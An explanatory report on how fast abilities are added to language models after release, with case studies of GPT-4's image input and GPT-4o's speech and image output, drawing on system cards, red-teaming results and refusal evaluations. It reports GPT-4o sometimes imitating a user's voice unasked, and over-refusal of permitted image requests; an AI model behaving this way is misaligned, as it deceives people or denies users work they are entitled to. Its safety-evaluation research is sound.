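# How quickly abilities are added to language models after release

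## What it means to add an ability to a released model

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text, and often images or sound, to produce language in response to a user's input. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, release new models several times a year. They also add abilities to models they have already released. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 3.5, one of its smaller models, as a text-only model on 4 November 2024. It began accepting images 112 days later, on 24 February 2025, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. Other models have gained speech, web search or control of a computer's mouse and keyboard after release.

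How quickly abilities are added to a model after release matters to anyone who tests models for dangers on release day or forecasts what AI systems will do a year from now. Measuring this requires definitions, because people use "the model" to mean several different things.

### Model, system and product

In the narrow sense, a model is its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. The deployed system is the weights plus everything that runs around them when a request comes in, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before each conversation), the tools the model can call, the filters that block dangerous requests or answers, and the router that picks a model for each request. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* also counts use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as part of the system. (A system card is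 a developer's report on how it tested a model or a new ability and which safeguards it added.) The product is what a customer uses, such as the ChatGPT app or the API (the interface through which other companies' software calls the model).

The same weights can behave differently in two products. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company periodically updates the system prompt of its Claude apps, and that these updates do not apply to the API. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) similarly divides post-release changes into three layers: the model layer, which covers new weights; the system layer, which covers prompts, classifiers, tool access, routing and computing budgets; and the surface layer, which covers differences between a chatbot and an API. A developer can add an ability at the model or system layer, but can only expose or hide what the system already does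 at the surface layer.

A snapshot is one fixed, dated version of a model's weights with its own identifier. An alias is a name that stays the same while the snapshot behind it may change. OpenAI's launch announcement in March 2023, *GPT-4*, said that developers who called "gpt-4" would get an alias that OpenAI would update to newer versions automatically, while "gpt-4-0314" would stay fixed until 14 June. Even specialists can confuse the two. Abraham and Bucknall give "claude-sonnet-4-6" as an example of an alias, but Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes it as a fixed snapshot. Anthropic also warns that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while a snapshot's weights and identifier stay the same, occasionally with small differences in behaviour.

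### Five routes to a new ability

Sometimes a model already has an ability at release, but the developer withholds it from the public. For example, a developer may train a model on text and images together but release only text input at first. It then tests image input with a small group, adds refusals and filters to address the problems found, and makes it generally available. OpenAI followed this process with GPT-4, finishing training in 2022 and announcing broad availability of image input in September 2023, according to the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023).

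Engineers can also add a new part to a finished model through further training. To add a modality (a kind of input or output, such as text, images, speech or video), they attach an encoder, a smaller network that turns an input such as a picture into the same kind of number sequences that the model already processes for words. They then train on pictures paired with text, either freezing the old weights or adjusting them a little, until the model can answer questions about the pictures. A new part can also add memory. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews a mechanism that retrieves passages similar to the text that a model is predicting, and puts the added training at less than 3.3% of the original training computation. An outsider often cannot tell a new part from an old ability that the developer has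 just switched on. For example, Anthropic has not specified in its release notes whether Haiku 3.5 could already process images in November 2024 or learned to do so during the 112 days.

A developer can connect a tool to a model without changing its weights. The developer adds a description of the tool to the text the model receives. When a question calls for the tool, the model outputs a request in a fixed format. A surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then continues. Anthropic launched a web search tool in its API on 7 May 2025, which gave Claude access to information newer than its training data. Some tools do require a little fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of data. Toolformer, a research model, learned to use tools including a calculator, a search engine and a calendar, and Davidson and colleagues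 estimate that this took about 0.1% of the original training computation. Developers do not separate tools from other abilities very strictly. OpenAI's page for its flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists image input as a feature, computer use as a tool, and web search as both.

A developer can also replace the model outright by training and testing a new version, giving it its own snapshot identifier and selling it under the same name. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 3.5 on 22 October 2024. On the same day it released tools that let the new version operate a computer, so adding this ability involved both a new snapshot and a new tool.

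A developer can also use more computation each time someone runs the model. The model may write out longer reasoning, produce many answers for a program to choose from, or work through a better scaffold, which is the program around a model that gives it tools and memory and feeds its outputs back to it so that it can work in many steps. On 16 October 2026, OpenAI began to let GPT-6 Pro, a setting for its higher-paying ChatGPT subscribers, divide a task among several agents that work in parallel, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. One research scaffold that Davidson and colleagues reviewed needed no further training but used about 80 times the usual computation on a programming test.

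Davidson and colleagues use the term post-training enhancements for techniques that improve an existing model's performance at a small fraction of its original training cost. Tools, prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolds are all examples. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show its best performance on a task. A capability overhang is the set of abilities that an existing model could show with better tools or elicitation but does not yet show in use. A model with a large overhang can gain abilities soon after release because nobody has to repeat the expensive original training.

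### Where the counting starts

The lag of an ability is the number of days from a starting event to the day users get it. There are three sensible starting events. The end of training is usually the earliest. Unveiling is the day the developer first shows or announces the ability in public. Initial release is the day people outside the developer and its test partners can first use the model in any form.

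Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March. On 1 June it demonstrates the model on stage, where the model talks aloud with a presenter. It releases the model for text only on 15 June and turns on speech on 1 September. Speech arrives 184 days after the end of training, 92 days after the demonstration and 78 days after the initial release. One newspaper could correctly report a wait of six months and another a wait of eleven weeks, because they count from different dates.

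Which figure to use depends on the question. For someone who tested the model on 15 June and wants to know how soon the tests went out of date, the figure is 78 days. For a customer who bought a subscription because of the demonstration, it is 92 days. The 184 days come closest to how long the company had the ability before the public did, but outsiders can seldom calculate such a figure exactly. OpenAI published the month in which GPT-4's training ended, August 2022, but gave only the year for the version with vision.

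An ability counts as added, and the measured time ends, when the first members of the public get it, even if they have to pay for it. Access for a hand-picked test partner does not count.

### Ability or feature

An ability, or capability, is a kind of task that the deployed system can do, so changes to price, usage limits or layout don't count. The ChatGPT release notes for October 2026 list new abilities, such as transcribing and summarising audio files, alongside other changes, such as account switching on phones and a new payment service for Vietnam. Most entries are easy to classify, but some recurring kinds of change are harder.

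A longer context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once, counts as a raised limit rather than a new ability, though this is the least comfortable of these classifications. In March 2023 OpenAI offered GPT-4 with a window of 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave limited access to a version with 32,768, about 50 pages. Anthropic opened a window of one million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4 on 12 August 2025, 82 days after that model's release. There is a real case for calling this an ability, because a lawyer who wants to find a contradiction between the second and the fortieth document of a file may never find it by feeding in one document at a time. But the system is still reading text and answering questions about it, and there is no obvious size at which a larger input becomes a new kind of task. A model that accepts a long text also may not handle it well. OpenAI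 said at launch that it was still improving GPT-4's quality on long inputs.

Memory across chats counts as an added ability of the system, even though the model's weights may not have changed. On 29 September 2025 Anthropic released a memory tool, in beta, that lets Claude store notes in one conversation and consult them in another. Users could already paste old notes into a new chat, but they had to keep and supply the notes themselves. With the tool, the system decides what to write down and looks it up later, which it could not do before.

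Opening access to free users does not count as adding an ability, however many people it affects, because the system can do nothing new. It can also hide a difference in what people get. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI began rolling out the model GPT-6 Sol to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers in ChatGPT's Chat tab, the part of the app for ordinary conversation. OpenAI said free users and Go subscribers would follow from the next day, but with a different model, GPT-6 Luna.

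Repairs don't count as added abilities either. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding fault that had made Sol and Luna worse at visual tasks, three days after it released the models to developers. Both models could already take images, and the fix made them handle images as intended.

### The same model or a successor

The name Claude Sonnet 3.5 covers two sets of weights, whose identifiers carry dates 124 days apart. They are two models if any retraining makes a new model, but one improved model if the name decides identity. OpenAI instead used a new number for GPT-6.1 Sol, which it released in September 2026, one week after GPT-6 Sol. The names do not show which pair differed more.

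Weights would be the better test of whether a model is still the same one, but outsiders cannot inspect them for most commercial models. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model on sale was the one described in its safety documents. This report therefore identifies a model by its public name, including the version number. An ability counts as an addition when it reaches users, by any of the five routes, of a model whose name and number have not changed. A model with a new number is a successor, and the abilities it has on its first day do not count as additions to the earlier model.

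The rule has one exception, for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If someone documents that they trained a new part onto such a model, the result counts as an addition even under a new name, because it can be compared with the old model.

General-purpose aliases do not count as names under this rule. OpenAI changed the snapshot behind "chat-latest" on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026, the last of these on the day GPT-6 Sol began to reach ChatGPT's Chat tab. Users cannot keep an earlier version under that name, because OpenAI's *Chat Latest* lists no other snapshot. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has kept "deepseek-chat" available since May 2024 while using it for several models in turn, as Abraham and Bucknall note. But any new ability in an update like the one OpenAI made to GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026 would count, because the model's number stayed the same.

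When models are identified by name, the measured speed of additions depends partly on how companies label their work. Anthropic now gives every new set of weights a new identifier, so an upgrade like the one to Sonnet 3.5 in 2024 would probably appear as a successor today, even if the engineering were identical.

### Why developers release in stages

Many lags are deliberate. In a staged release, the developer gives one group after another access to a model or an ability, often starting with a few partners, and watches what happens before adding more people.

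One reason to limit access to an ability at first is to learn from real use. Before OpenAI opened GPT-4's image input to the public, it gave more than a thousand testers access over three months. It sampled their traffic for attempts to identify people in photographs, get medical advice and solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors, and used the findings to refine its evaluations and safeguards. Another reason is limited computing power. OpenAI expected a severe shortage of capacity for GPT-4 and let developers in from a waiting list as supply allowed. Sometimes the ability is too slow. *Everything You Need to Know About GPT-4* reported that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the company was still working to speed up GPT-4's image input. Some restrictions have no announced end. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations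 it had verified, alongside Claude Fable 5.2, a model for general sale that it describes as having the same capabilities.

These are the developers' own explanations. For GPT-4's images, the system card emphasizes safety and Brockman emphasizes speed, and both explanations may well be true. The dates do not show how much of a lag was due to engineering and how much to caution or a shortage of chips, so a lag is best read as an upper limit on the time the technical work needed after the starting event.

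## Image understanding in GPT-4, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 as a model that takes text and images and answers in text. ChatGPT Plus subscribers and a first group of developers from a waiting list could use it from that day, but only with text input. Image input was still a research preview, which OpenAI was preparing for wider use with a single partner, Be My Eyes, a Danish startup whose app connects blind people with sighted volunteers. Each lag below starts from 14 March 2023, the date of both the announcement and the initial release.

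| Date | Who could use GPT-4's image input | Days since 14 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | Be My Eyes, as a test partner | 0 |
| 18 July 2023 | Users of Microsoft's Bing Chat | 126 |
| 25 September 2023 | ChatGPT Plus and Enterprise subscribers | 195 |
| 6 November 2023 | Developers, through a preview model | 237 |
| 9 April 2024 | Developers, through the regular GPT-4 Turbo model | 392 |

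The public could first give GPT-4 images through Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, 126 days after the model's release. ChatGPT's customers got image input after 195 days. According to Microsoft's *Furthering our AI ambitions* (2023), the Bing feature used GPT-4 and let "anyone upload images". Bing's version may have been more limited, since some early users got a message that a "privacy blur" hid faces from the chatbot.

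OpenAI planned to roll out image understanding in ChatGPT over two weeks (*ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak*, 2023), so the last subscribers may have waited 209 days after GPT-4's release. *GPT-4 Opens Its Eyes*, a newsletter article, dates the start of the rollout to 24 September, one day before OpenAI's announcement.

Developers got image input another 42 days later, on 6 November, when OpenAI released "gpt-4-vision-preview". This was a version of GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper next-generation model that OpenAI introduced the same day. OpenAI planned to add vision to the main GPT-4 Turbo model with a stable release "in the coming weeks", but that took 155 days. From 9 April 2024 developers could use images in a regular production model and, as VentureBeat reported, combine them with function calling, a format for a model's requests to outside software. Because GPT-4 Turbo has a different name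 from GPT-4, the 237 and 392 days from GPT-4's release to these two dates measure how long developers waited to build with image input, rather than how long the original model took to gain it.

The wait is much longer when counted from the end of training. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, between 390 and 420 days before ChatGPT subscribers could upload a picture. The version with vision finished training by the end of 2022, at least 268 days before they could do so.

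Image input is now normal at launch: GPT-6 Sol, for example, could take images when OpenAI released it to developers in September 2026.

### What the March 2023 results showed

OpenAI published evidence that GPT-4 could read images six months before ChatGPT could read them. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares two versions of GPT-4, one with vision and one without, on the same exams and coding tests, with images supplied where a question required them. Of the 34 results, 25 were identical, and the version with vision did better on seven and worse on two. One of its larger gains was on the quantitative part of the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions, where it scored 163 out of 170 (about the 80th percentile), compared with 157 (about the 62nd) for the version without vision.

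These differences are a poor measure of how well the model understood images. The version with vision scored 12 points higher than the text-only version, out of 150, on the AMC 12, an American school mathematics contest, but 6 points lower on the AMC 10, the contest for younger pupils. It also scored four points higher on the verbal part of the GRE, which tests reading and vocabulary. Chance, or some other difference between the two versions, must explain some of the gap. The results are better evidence that a finished model could accept images and still match the text-only version on almost every test.

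OpenAI also claimed that GPT-4 was about as capable with documents, photographs, diagrams and screenshots as it was with text alone. As an example, it published the model's explanation of a visual joke in which someone has plugged a bulky old monitor connector into a smartphone. The launch announcement included preliminary scores on a small set of academic vision tests, but OpenAI cautioned that these did not fully represent the model's abilities because staff were still discovering new tasks that GPT-4 could do.

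A careful reader in March 2023 could therefore have concluded that the research was largely done. The model could already interpret many kinds of image, and public access depended on testing, computing capacity and a decision to release, though the reader could not have worked out the date. Exam scores gave little idea of how the model would handle a badly lit photograph of a menu, a medical scan or a stranger's face. OpenAI learned much of this from its testers over the following months.

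### What early users reported

Be My Eyes used GPT-4's image input to build Be My AI, a tool that describes photographs blind users take with their phones. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested it from March to early August 2023. OpenAI reported in the GPT-4V system card that by September the group had grown to 16,000 people, who asked for an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

The testers found it very useful but said it sometimes made things up. Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in New Zealand, used it to tell the shampoo from the conditioner in a hotel bathroom, the Deccan Herald reported in July 2023. It also confidently described nonexistent buttons on a remote control to him, and a nonexistent menu item to another tester. These errors are particularly bad for blind users, who often cannot check the description against the picture. Be My Eyes saw errors become rarer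 and less severe during the pilot, and testers noticed the model getting better at reading printed text. The company still warned users not to rely on the tool for reading prescriptions, checking ingredient lists or crossing the street, and let them switch to a human volunteer at any point.

OpenAI saw more ordinary requests in its test with other users. In the sample of prompts it analysed from July and August, 20% were requests for a general description or explanation of an image. Some of the others were riskier, including questions about diagnoses, treatments and medicines, and requests that raised privacy concerns.

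### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI used two kinds of quantitative test. In a refusal evaluation, it counted how often the model declined a risky request. In an accuracy evaluation, it gave the model five possible answers and counted how often the model chose the right one. The tests covered five areas:

- harmful content, such as requests for help with illegal acts
- bias and unfounded claims about people, including whether the model recognised gender, race and age equally well across groups
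- privacy, meaning the identification of people and places
- cybersecurity, meaning the solving of CAPTCHAs
- jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards

OpenAI also converted existing text tests into image form, to check that pictures did not offer an easy way around safeguards built for words.

After further training on refusals, the model refused in 97.2% of its answers to requests for illicit advice and 100% of its answers to requests for ungrounded inferences, such as judging someone's personality from a photograph. Both figures are shares of the model's answers to a set of test prompts, and OpenAI did not publish the number of answers. OpenAI also measured how often the model refused in the right style, meaning briefly, and this rose from 44.4% to 72.2% for illicit advice and from 7.5% to 50% for ungrounded inferences.

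The test sets may have been quite small. All three figures for illicit advice fit a set of 36 answers (35, 16 and 26 out of 36), and 7.5% is exactly 3 out of 40, though larger sets would fit too. Small sets would make the figures weaker evidence. With 36 answers, one more failure would have lowered the 97.2% by almost three percentage points. A model with a true failure rate of 7% would still get a perfect score on 40 answers about one time in twenty.

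OpenAI also reported meeting its internal target of 100% refusals on a set of prohibited text requests presented as screenshots. It did this by combining the retrained model with a separate refusal system. As a further safeguard, it used software to extract any text from uploaded images and checked that text for prohibited content. OpenAI made all of these measurements itself, on its own test sets, and a high score on known attacks is weaker evidence about attacks that nobody has tried yet.

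### What the red teamers found

OpenAI also asked outside experts, known as red teamers, to look for faults in the model by hand. Those who tested it on science found that it could understand complicated material, including specialised images from research papers and diagrams with detailed labels. It could sometimes critically assess claims from recent papers. But it sometimes merged two adjacent labels into a term that does not exist. It also missed mathematical symbols, misjudged where things were in an image and misread colour coding. It misidentified some drugs from drawings of their chemical structure, though it occasionally recognised a poisonous mushroom. OpenAI concluded that nobody should use the model to identify dangerous compounds or foods.

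In medicine, the main problem was inconsistency. The model could answer a question about an image correctly and then get the same question wrong. It could also confuse left and right. Doctors read a scan as if the patient were facing them, so the right side of the image shows the left side of the body. A model that doesn't apply this convention may place a disease on the wrong side. OpenAI judged this version unfit for any medical function.

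OpenAI used public datasets to test geolocation, the task of working out where someone took a photograph. It found that the model often could not narrow the location further than the city. OpenAI considered this a limit on the privacy risk, since a city alone seldom reveals where a particular person is. However, someone who already knows a good deal about a person may need only the city to find them.

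The red teamers found that the model's refusals around extremist symbols were inconsistent and that it could not reliably detect disinformation. Its advice could also depend on the order of the pictures. When they showed it state flags and asked which state to move to, it favoured whichever flag came first.

OpenAI did not make weapons development or self-replication a focus of this work. It carried over its assessment of GPT-4 from March because it judged that image input does not meaningfully change what the model can do in those areas. This is the most debatable judgement in the card, because OpenAI also observed there that the model's growing skill with scientific images could make it appear useful for certain dangerous tasks, although its errors limited that use. OpenAI may well have been right about a model this unreliable, but the argument gets weaker as models get better at reading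 scientific images.

### Rules on identifying people

The most visible disagreement of the test period was about faces. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that GPT-4 could mainly identify public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. According to the Deccan Herald, it recognised Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but not other employees. It could also get names wrong, and Agarwal expected that it might confuse one famous technology executive with another. Identifying faces also carried a legal risk, because laws in Illinois and Europe require consent to use biometric information.

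OpenAI decided that the released model should refuse to say who is in a photograph, whether two photographs show the same person, or what someone's age or race is. It tested this on public datasets of celebrities and members of the US Congress, and on photographs of employees, who stood in for private individuals. OpenAI found it could make the model refuse more than 98% of such requests and reduce its accuracy to 0%. Random guessing among five options would be right 20% of the time, so a score of zero suggests that the model was declining to answer rather than failing to recognise people.

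The restriction was hard on blind users, who had the most to gain from image input. Mosen's app stopped describing faces during the test, and he felt that he should have the same information as a sighted person. The problem was still unresolved on 18 September 2023, a week before the ChatGPT announcement, when Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) warned users that the tool might blur faces, leave them out of descriptions or refuse some photographs. The company distinguished between identifying people, which it accepted would take longer because of the law, and giving basic descriptions, which blind people need to check their own appearance or follow a family photo album. OpenAI adopted this distinction in the system card. It was designing a way for Be My Eyes to describe faces without naming anyone, and it left open whether a model should identify public figures such as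 Alan Turing.

### Why the release took six months

There is good evidence that safety work took up much of the interval. In March, Fast Company Middle East reported that image input was in preview while OpenAI ran additional safety tests. In July, Agarwal said OpenAI was still working out how to handle faces and other safety concerns before a wide release. Some of the work drew on the user traffic from July and August, so it cannot have happened in the spring. OpenAI also published answers from early and launch versions of the model side by side, and the launch version refused requests that the early one had answered. However, OpenAI could have done this work during a delay that would have happened anyway.

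The evidence for a shortage of computing capacity is second-hand but comes from a more candid setting, a May 2023 meeting in London between Altman and about 20 developers and startup executives. *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout* (Kahn, 2023) describes an account by one attendee, Raza Habib, the chief executive of the startup Humanloop. Habib wrote that a shortage of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, was delaying OpenAI's plans, and that image input was a priority for 2024. A surviving copy of his post, *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman*, includes the more specific claim that image input "can't be extended to everyone until after more GPUs come online". Habib took the post down at OpenAI's request, but his account is consistent with OpenAI's public warning about capacity in March and Brockman's remark about speed.

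ChatGPT's paying subscribers got image input in September 2023, about three months before 2024 began. Chips may have arrived early, or OpenAI may have changed its priorities. Altman may also have meant a wider release by "everyone", since developers and free users did not yet have access in September. Image input became generally available to developers in 2024. The models had also become cheaper to run by then. In November 2023, OpenAI charged a third as much for text input to GPT-4 Turbo as to GPT-4, and attributed the lower price to performance improvements. An image of 1080 by 1080 pixels cost $0.00765, the same as 765 tokens of text.

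Competition and product planning may also have affected the dates, though the evidence is circumstantial. Google added image search to its chatbot Bard a week before Bing's public launch, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat Now Supports Visual Search* (2023). The Decoder had suggested after the London meeting that Google's coming Gemini model might get a head start in handling images. OpenAI then announced images and voice for ChatGPT together, and gave developers image input on the day of its developer conference, alongside dozens of other changes. A company that groups announcements this way may hold back a finished feature for a few weeks, though this evidence doesn't show that OpenAI did so with image input.

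Bing is the best check on these explanations because it offered image input 69 days before ChatGPT did. By July, then, GPT-4 could handle images well enough for a public product, there was enough computing power to serve at least Bing's users, and Microsoft and OpenAI considered some set of safeguards good enough for release. Unfinished basic engineering is therefore a hard way to explain the last 69 days. Bing's release also weakens the strictest version of the safety explanation. According to Popular Science's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and talk to some users*, OpenAI had said it would not release any version to the public before it better understood how people could misuse it. But Bing had its own product design, and blurring faces is a cruder safeguard than training a model to refuse particular questions about them. OpenAI may have wanted the second kind before it opened image input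 to its own customers.

It is most likely that capacity was the tighter limit in spring, when OpenAI was rationing even text access to GPT-4, and that safeguards for images of people mattered more in summer. OpenAI made GPT-4's text input generally available to developers in July, which suggests that the shortage was easing by then. We can't divide the 195 days between the two causes without knowing when OpenAI first had enough chips to serve images to ChatGPT's subscribers and when it first judged the safeguards adequate, and the system card gives neither date.

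## Speech, video and image output in GPT-4o, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o, its next flagship model after GPT-4, on 13 May 2024. *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), the launch announcement, describes a single model that takes in any mix of text, sound, images and video and produces any mix of text, sound and images. At launch, users could give it only text and images, and it answered only in text. OpenAI held back speech, live video and image output, compared with one ability for GPT-4, and released them over about the next ten months. It announced and released the model on the same day, so each lag is the same whether measured from announcement or release.

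| Date | Ability | Who got it | Days since 13 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | Speech | A small group of ChatGPT Plus subscribers | 78 |
| 24 September 2024 | Speech | All Plus and Team subscribers outside most of Europe | 134 |
| 12 December 2024 | Live video and screen sharing | Team subscribers and most Plus and Pro subscribers, outside most of Europe | 213 |
| 25 March 2025 | Image output | Plus, Pro and Team subscribers | 316 |

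The 78 days for speech run only to the start of limited access. OpenAI picked the first group from its ordinary subscribers, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI opens limited access to ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode on mobile* noted that it was unclear how OpenAI chose them. General access for paying customers began after 134 days, though business and university customers waited another week, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI rolls out new voice assistant to all paid ChatGPT users* (2024). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of Advanced Voice to All Plus and Team Subscribers* reported that the rollout at first excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein.

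Live video lets a user point a phone's camera at something, or share the phone's screen, and talk with the model about it. OpenAI expected the rollout to take a week, according to a copy of its release notes on Devicebase (2024). The rollout left out the same European countries as before, except for the United Kingdom. Quartz reported that business and university customers would get the feature in January.

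*Introducing 4o Image Generation* (OpenAI, 2025) included free users in the rollout of GPT-4o's image generation that began on 25 March. Free users got the feature later than subscribers because demand was so high, according to *GPT-4o Enhanced Image Generation*, a software vendor's blog post by Ellis (2025). OpenAI planned to give developers access within a few weeks.

### One model in place of three

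Before GPT-4o, ChatGPT could hold spoken conversations through a chain of three models. One model transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third model read it aloud. OpenAI reported average response times of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. Because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received and wrote only text in this chain, they could not detect tone of voice or background noise, tell several speakers apart, or produce laughter or singing.

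OpenAI trained GPT-4o on text, images and sound together, so that one neural network takes in the user's speech and produces the spoken answer. The company reported an average response time of 320 milliseconds and a minimum of 232, which is close to how fast people answer each other. The average is about a seventeenth of the wait with GPT-4. These are OpenAI's own figures from before the public could talk to the model, when the company was still working on serving millions of people at that speed.

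ChatGPT made images through a similar hand-off. The language model rewrote the user's request in more detail and passed it to DALL-E 3, a separate diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. Nathan Lambert (2025) explained in *GPT-4o's images and lessons from native input-output multimodality* that images did not really work as inputs in this arrangement. With native image output, GPT-4o generates the picture itself and can use an uploaded photograph or anything earlier in the conversation. OpenAI calls the method autoregressive, meaning that the model produces an image piece by piece, each depending on the ones before. Lambert's best guess was that a diffusion model then refines the result.

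The older parts stayed in ChatGPT until their replacements arrived, and this misled many users. Two days after the launch, the software developer Simon Willison pointed out in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet* (2024) that the app displayed "4o" at the top of the screen but its voice button still started the old chain. OpenAI added a notice to its iPhone app the next day. The same confusion returned in March 2025, when, according to Willison's *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, DALL-E was still making pictures for some users and the screen did not show this.

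ChatGPT could talk and make pictures with GPT-4o selected from the day the model was released. The later speech and image releases added abilities that the earlier chain of separate models lacked, such as responding to a tone of voice or editing an uploaded photograph.

### The delay of June 2024

In May, OpenAI expected to start testing speech with Plus subscribers "in the coming weeks". It then planned to start in late June, but postponed the test by a month. In a statement reproduced in 9to5Google's *ChatGPT’s upgraded Voice Mode is being delayed*, OpenAI said it was improving the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content, working on the user experience, and preparing its infrastructure to serve millions of people in real time. It planned to give all Plus subscribers access in the fall.

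The model could already speak by then. A few users got the new voice by accident in June, and *Accidental GPT-4o voice preview* (Willison, 2024) describes a recording of the model telling a spooky story with thunder in the background. OpenAI confirmed the accident to Tom's Guide. The company then kept to its revised schedule, releasing the voice to a first group of users on 30 July and widely in the first days of autumn.

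However, subscribers got less than OpenAI had demonstrated, so a single release date for "speech" does not cover every ability shown. The assistant sang in the May demonstration (Axios, 2024), but for the first test group, OpenAI instructed the model not to sing and added filters to block music, as part of its precautions against reproducing copyrighted material. DailyAI's *OpenAI finally rolls out ChatGPT's voice assistant to paid users* (2024) noted in September that some of the demonstrated abilities were still missing. ChatGPT's voice mode still would not sing when Lambert wrote about it on 30 March 2025, 321 days after the demonstration.

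### What OpenAI tested for speech

OpenAI published the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, nine days after the first subscribers got speech and 47 days before the wide release. More than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, had tested successive versions of the model from early March to late June. This supports OpenAI's explanation for the delay, since the testing was still under way when it had planned to open speech to subscribers.

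One risk was that the model would speak in a voice other than its preset ones, which could help fraudsters impersonate people. In rare cases during testing, it imitated the user's own voice without being asked. OpenAI trained the model on recordings of the preset voices and added a classifier, a program that checks the voice during a conversation and ends the conversation if the voice doesn't match the preset. On OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. About 4% of its alarms in English and 5% in other languages were false.

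OpenAI also trained the model not to identify people by their voices. The model should refuse to name a celebrity who says a random sentence, but it may name Abraham Lincoln when a stranger recites the opening of the Gettysburg Address. Between an early version and the released one, correct refusals rose from 83% to 98%, and correct answers to permitted questions rose from 70% to 83%. When users ask about a speaker's traits, the model should refuse to guess at intelligence but may give a hedged answer about an accent. Correct responses to these questions rose from 60% to 84%.

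To test persuasion, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race. Participants listened to an audio clip or held a conversation, with either GPT-4o or a human as the speaker, and OpenAI measured how far their political opinions shifted. The AI clips shifted opinions 78% as much as the human clips, and the AI conversations 65% as much as the human ones. After a week the effects of both were below one per cent. OpenAI rated the voice as low risk. The model's overall rating of medium came from its text, which was more persuasive than professional human writing in three of twelve comparisons, though not in aggregate.

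For many of the speech tests, OpenAI converted existing text prompts into synthetic speech. In these tests, 93% of spoken answers were safe, compared with 95% of written ones, which suggested that the safeguards carried over well. OpenAI acknowledged that the synthetic prompts might not capture background noise or people talking over each other, as happens in cars and kitchens. The results are therefore least reliable for these conditions, and OpenAI reported anecdotal evidence that noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the safeguards.

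OpenAI thought a human-sounding voice might encourage emotional attachment to the model, but it had not measured this. It had noticed early users telling the model things like "This is our last day together", and planned to study attachment further.

### What OpenAI tested for image output

OpenAI published its tests of image output on launch day, in the *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). As safeguards, the chat model can refuse a request, filters can block a prompt before the model makes a picture, and further filters check the finished picture. OpenAI measured how often the system avoided producing a prohibited image and how often it accepted a permitted request.

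| Test prompts | Safe, filters only | Safe, filters and refusals | Allowed requests accepted, filters only | Allowed requests accepted, filters and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From human red teamers | 95.5% | 97.1% | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Generated automatically | 96.9% | 97.5% | 89.9% | 83.0% |
| Based on real-world scenarios | 92.9% | 93.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

On the red teamers' prompts, letting the chat model refuse cut failures from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised wrongly refused requests from 5.9% to 14.4%. The trade-off was worst for violent, abusive or hateful images, where the system refused about a fifth of the allowed requests from human red teamers and still failed on 4.8% of the safety test. The real-world prompts had the highest failure rate, nearly 7%. OpenAI drew these prompts from its safety categories, so this is not the failure rate for ordinary pictures.

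Some of the figures deserve caution. OpenAI reported a safety score of 99.9% for instructions for illegal activities, based on 25 examples from human testers. If each example either passes or fails, running the 25 once cannot give that score, so OpenAI must have run them repeatedly or scored them another way.

At launch, OpenAI did not let users edit photographs of real-looking children. It built a classifier to enforce this, which caught 97% of 1,113 such images. OpenAI deliberately made the classifier cautious, so it correctly labelled only 78% of the adults. OpenAI also compared the new system with DALL-E 3 on requests that left a person's appearance open, such as "a doctor". The share of men in pictures of individuals fell from 86% to 79%, and the share classed as white fell from 90% to 67%.

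OpenAI had tried to stop DALL-E from depicting any public figure, but it allowed GPT-4o to depict adult public figures unless they opted out. It was stricter about art, and made GPT-4o refuse requests to imitate a named living artist.

OpenAI ran no new tests of image output for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. It judged that its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for such testing, did not require any, and it relied on its original evaluations of GPT-4o. But it warned in the addendum that, without safeguards, image output could provide schematics for making weapons. OpenAI published no measurement of how much pictures add to what the model could already explain in words, though they may add little.

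### Google's earlier release

Google released native image output to the public 13 days before OpenAI did. It gave the feature to trusted testers of its model Gemini 2.0 Flash in December 2024 and opened it to developers on 12 March 2025, as Kampf and Brichtova (2025) announced in *Experiment with Gemini 2.0 Flash native image generation*. Google's lag was between 71 and 101 days, depending on which day in December testers got access, compared with 316 days for OpenAI.

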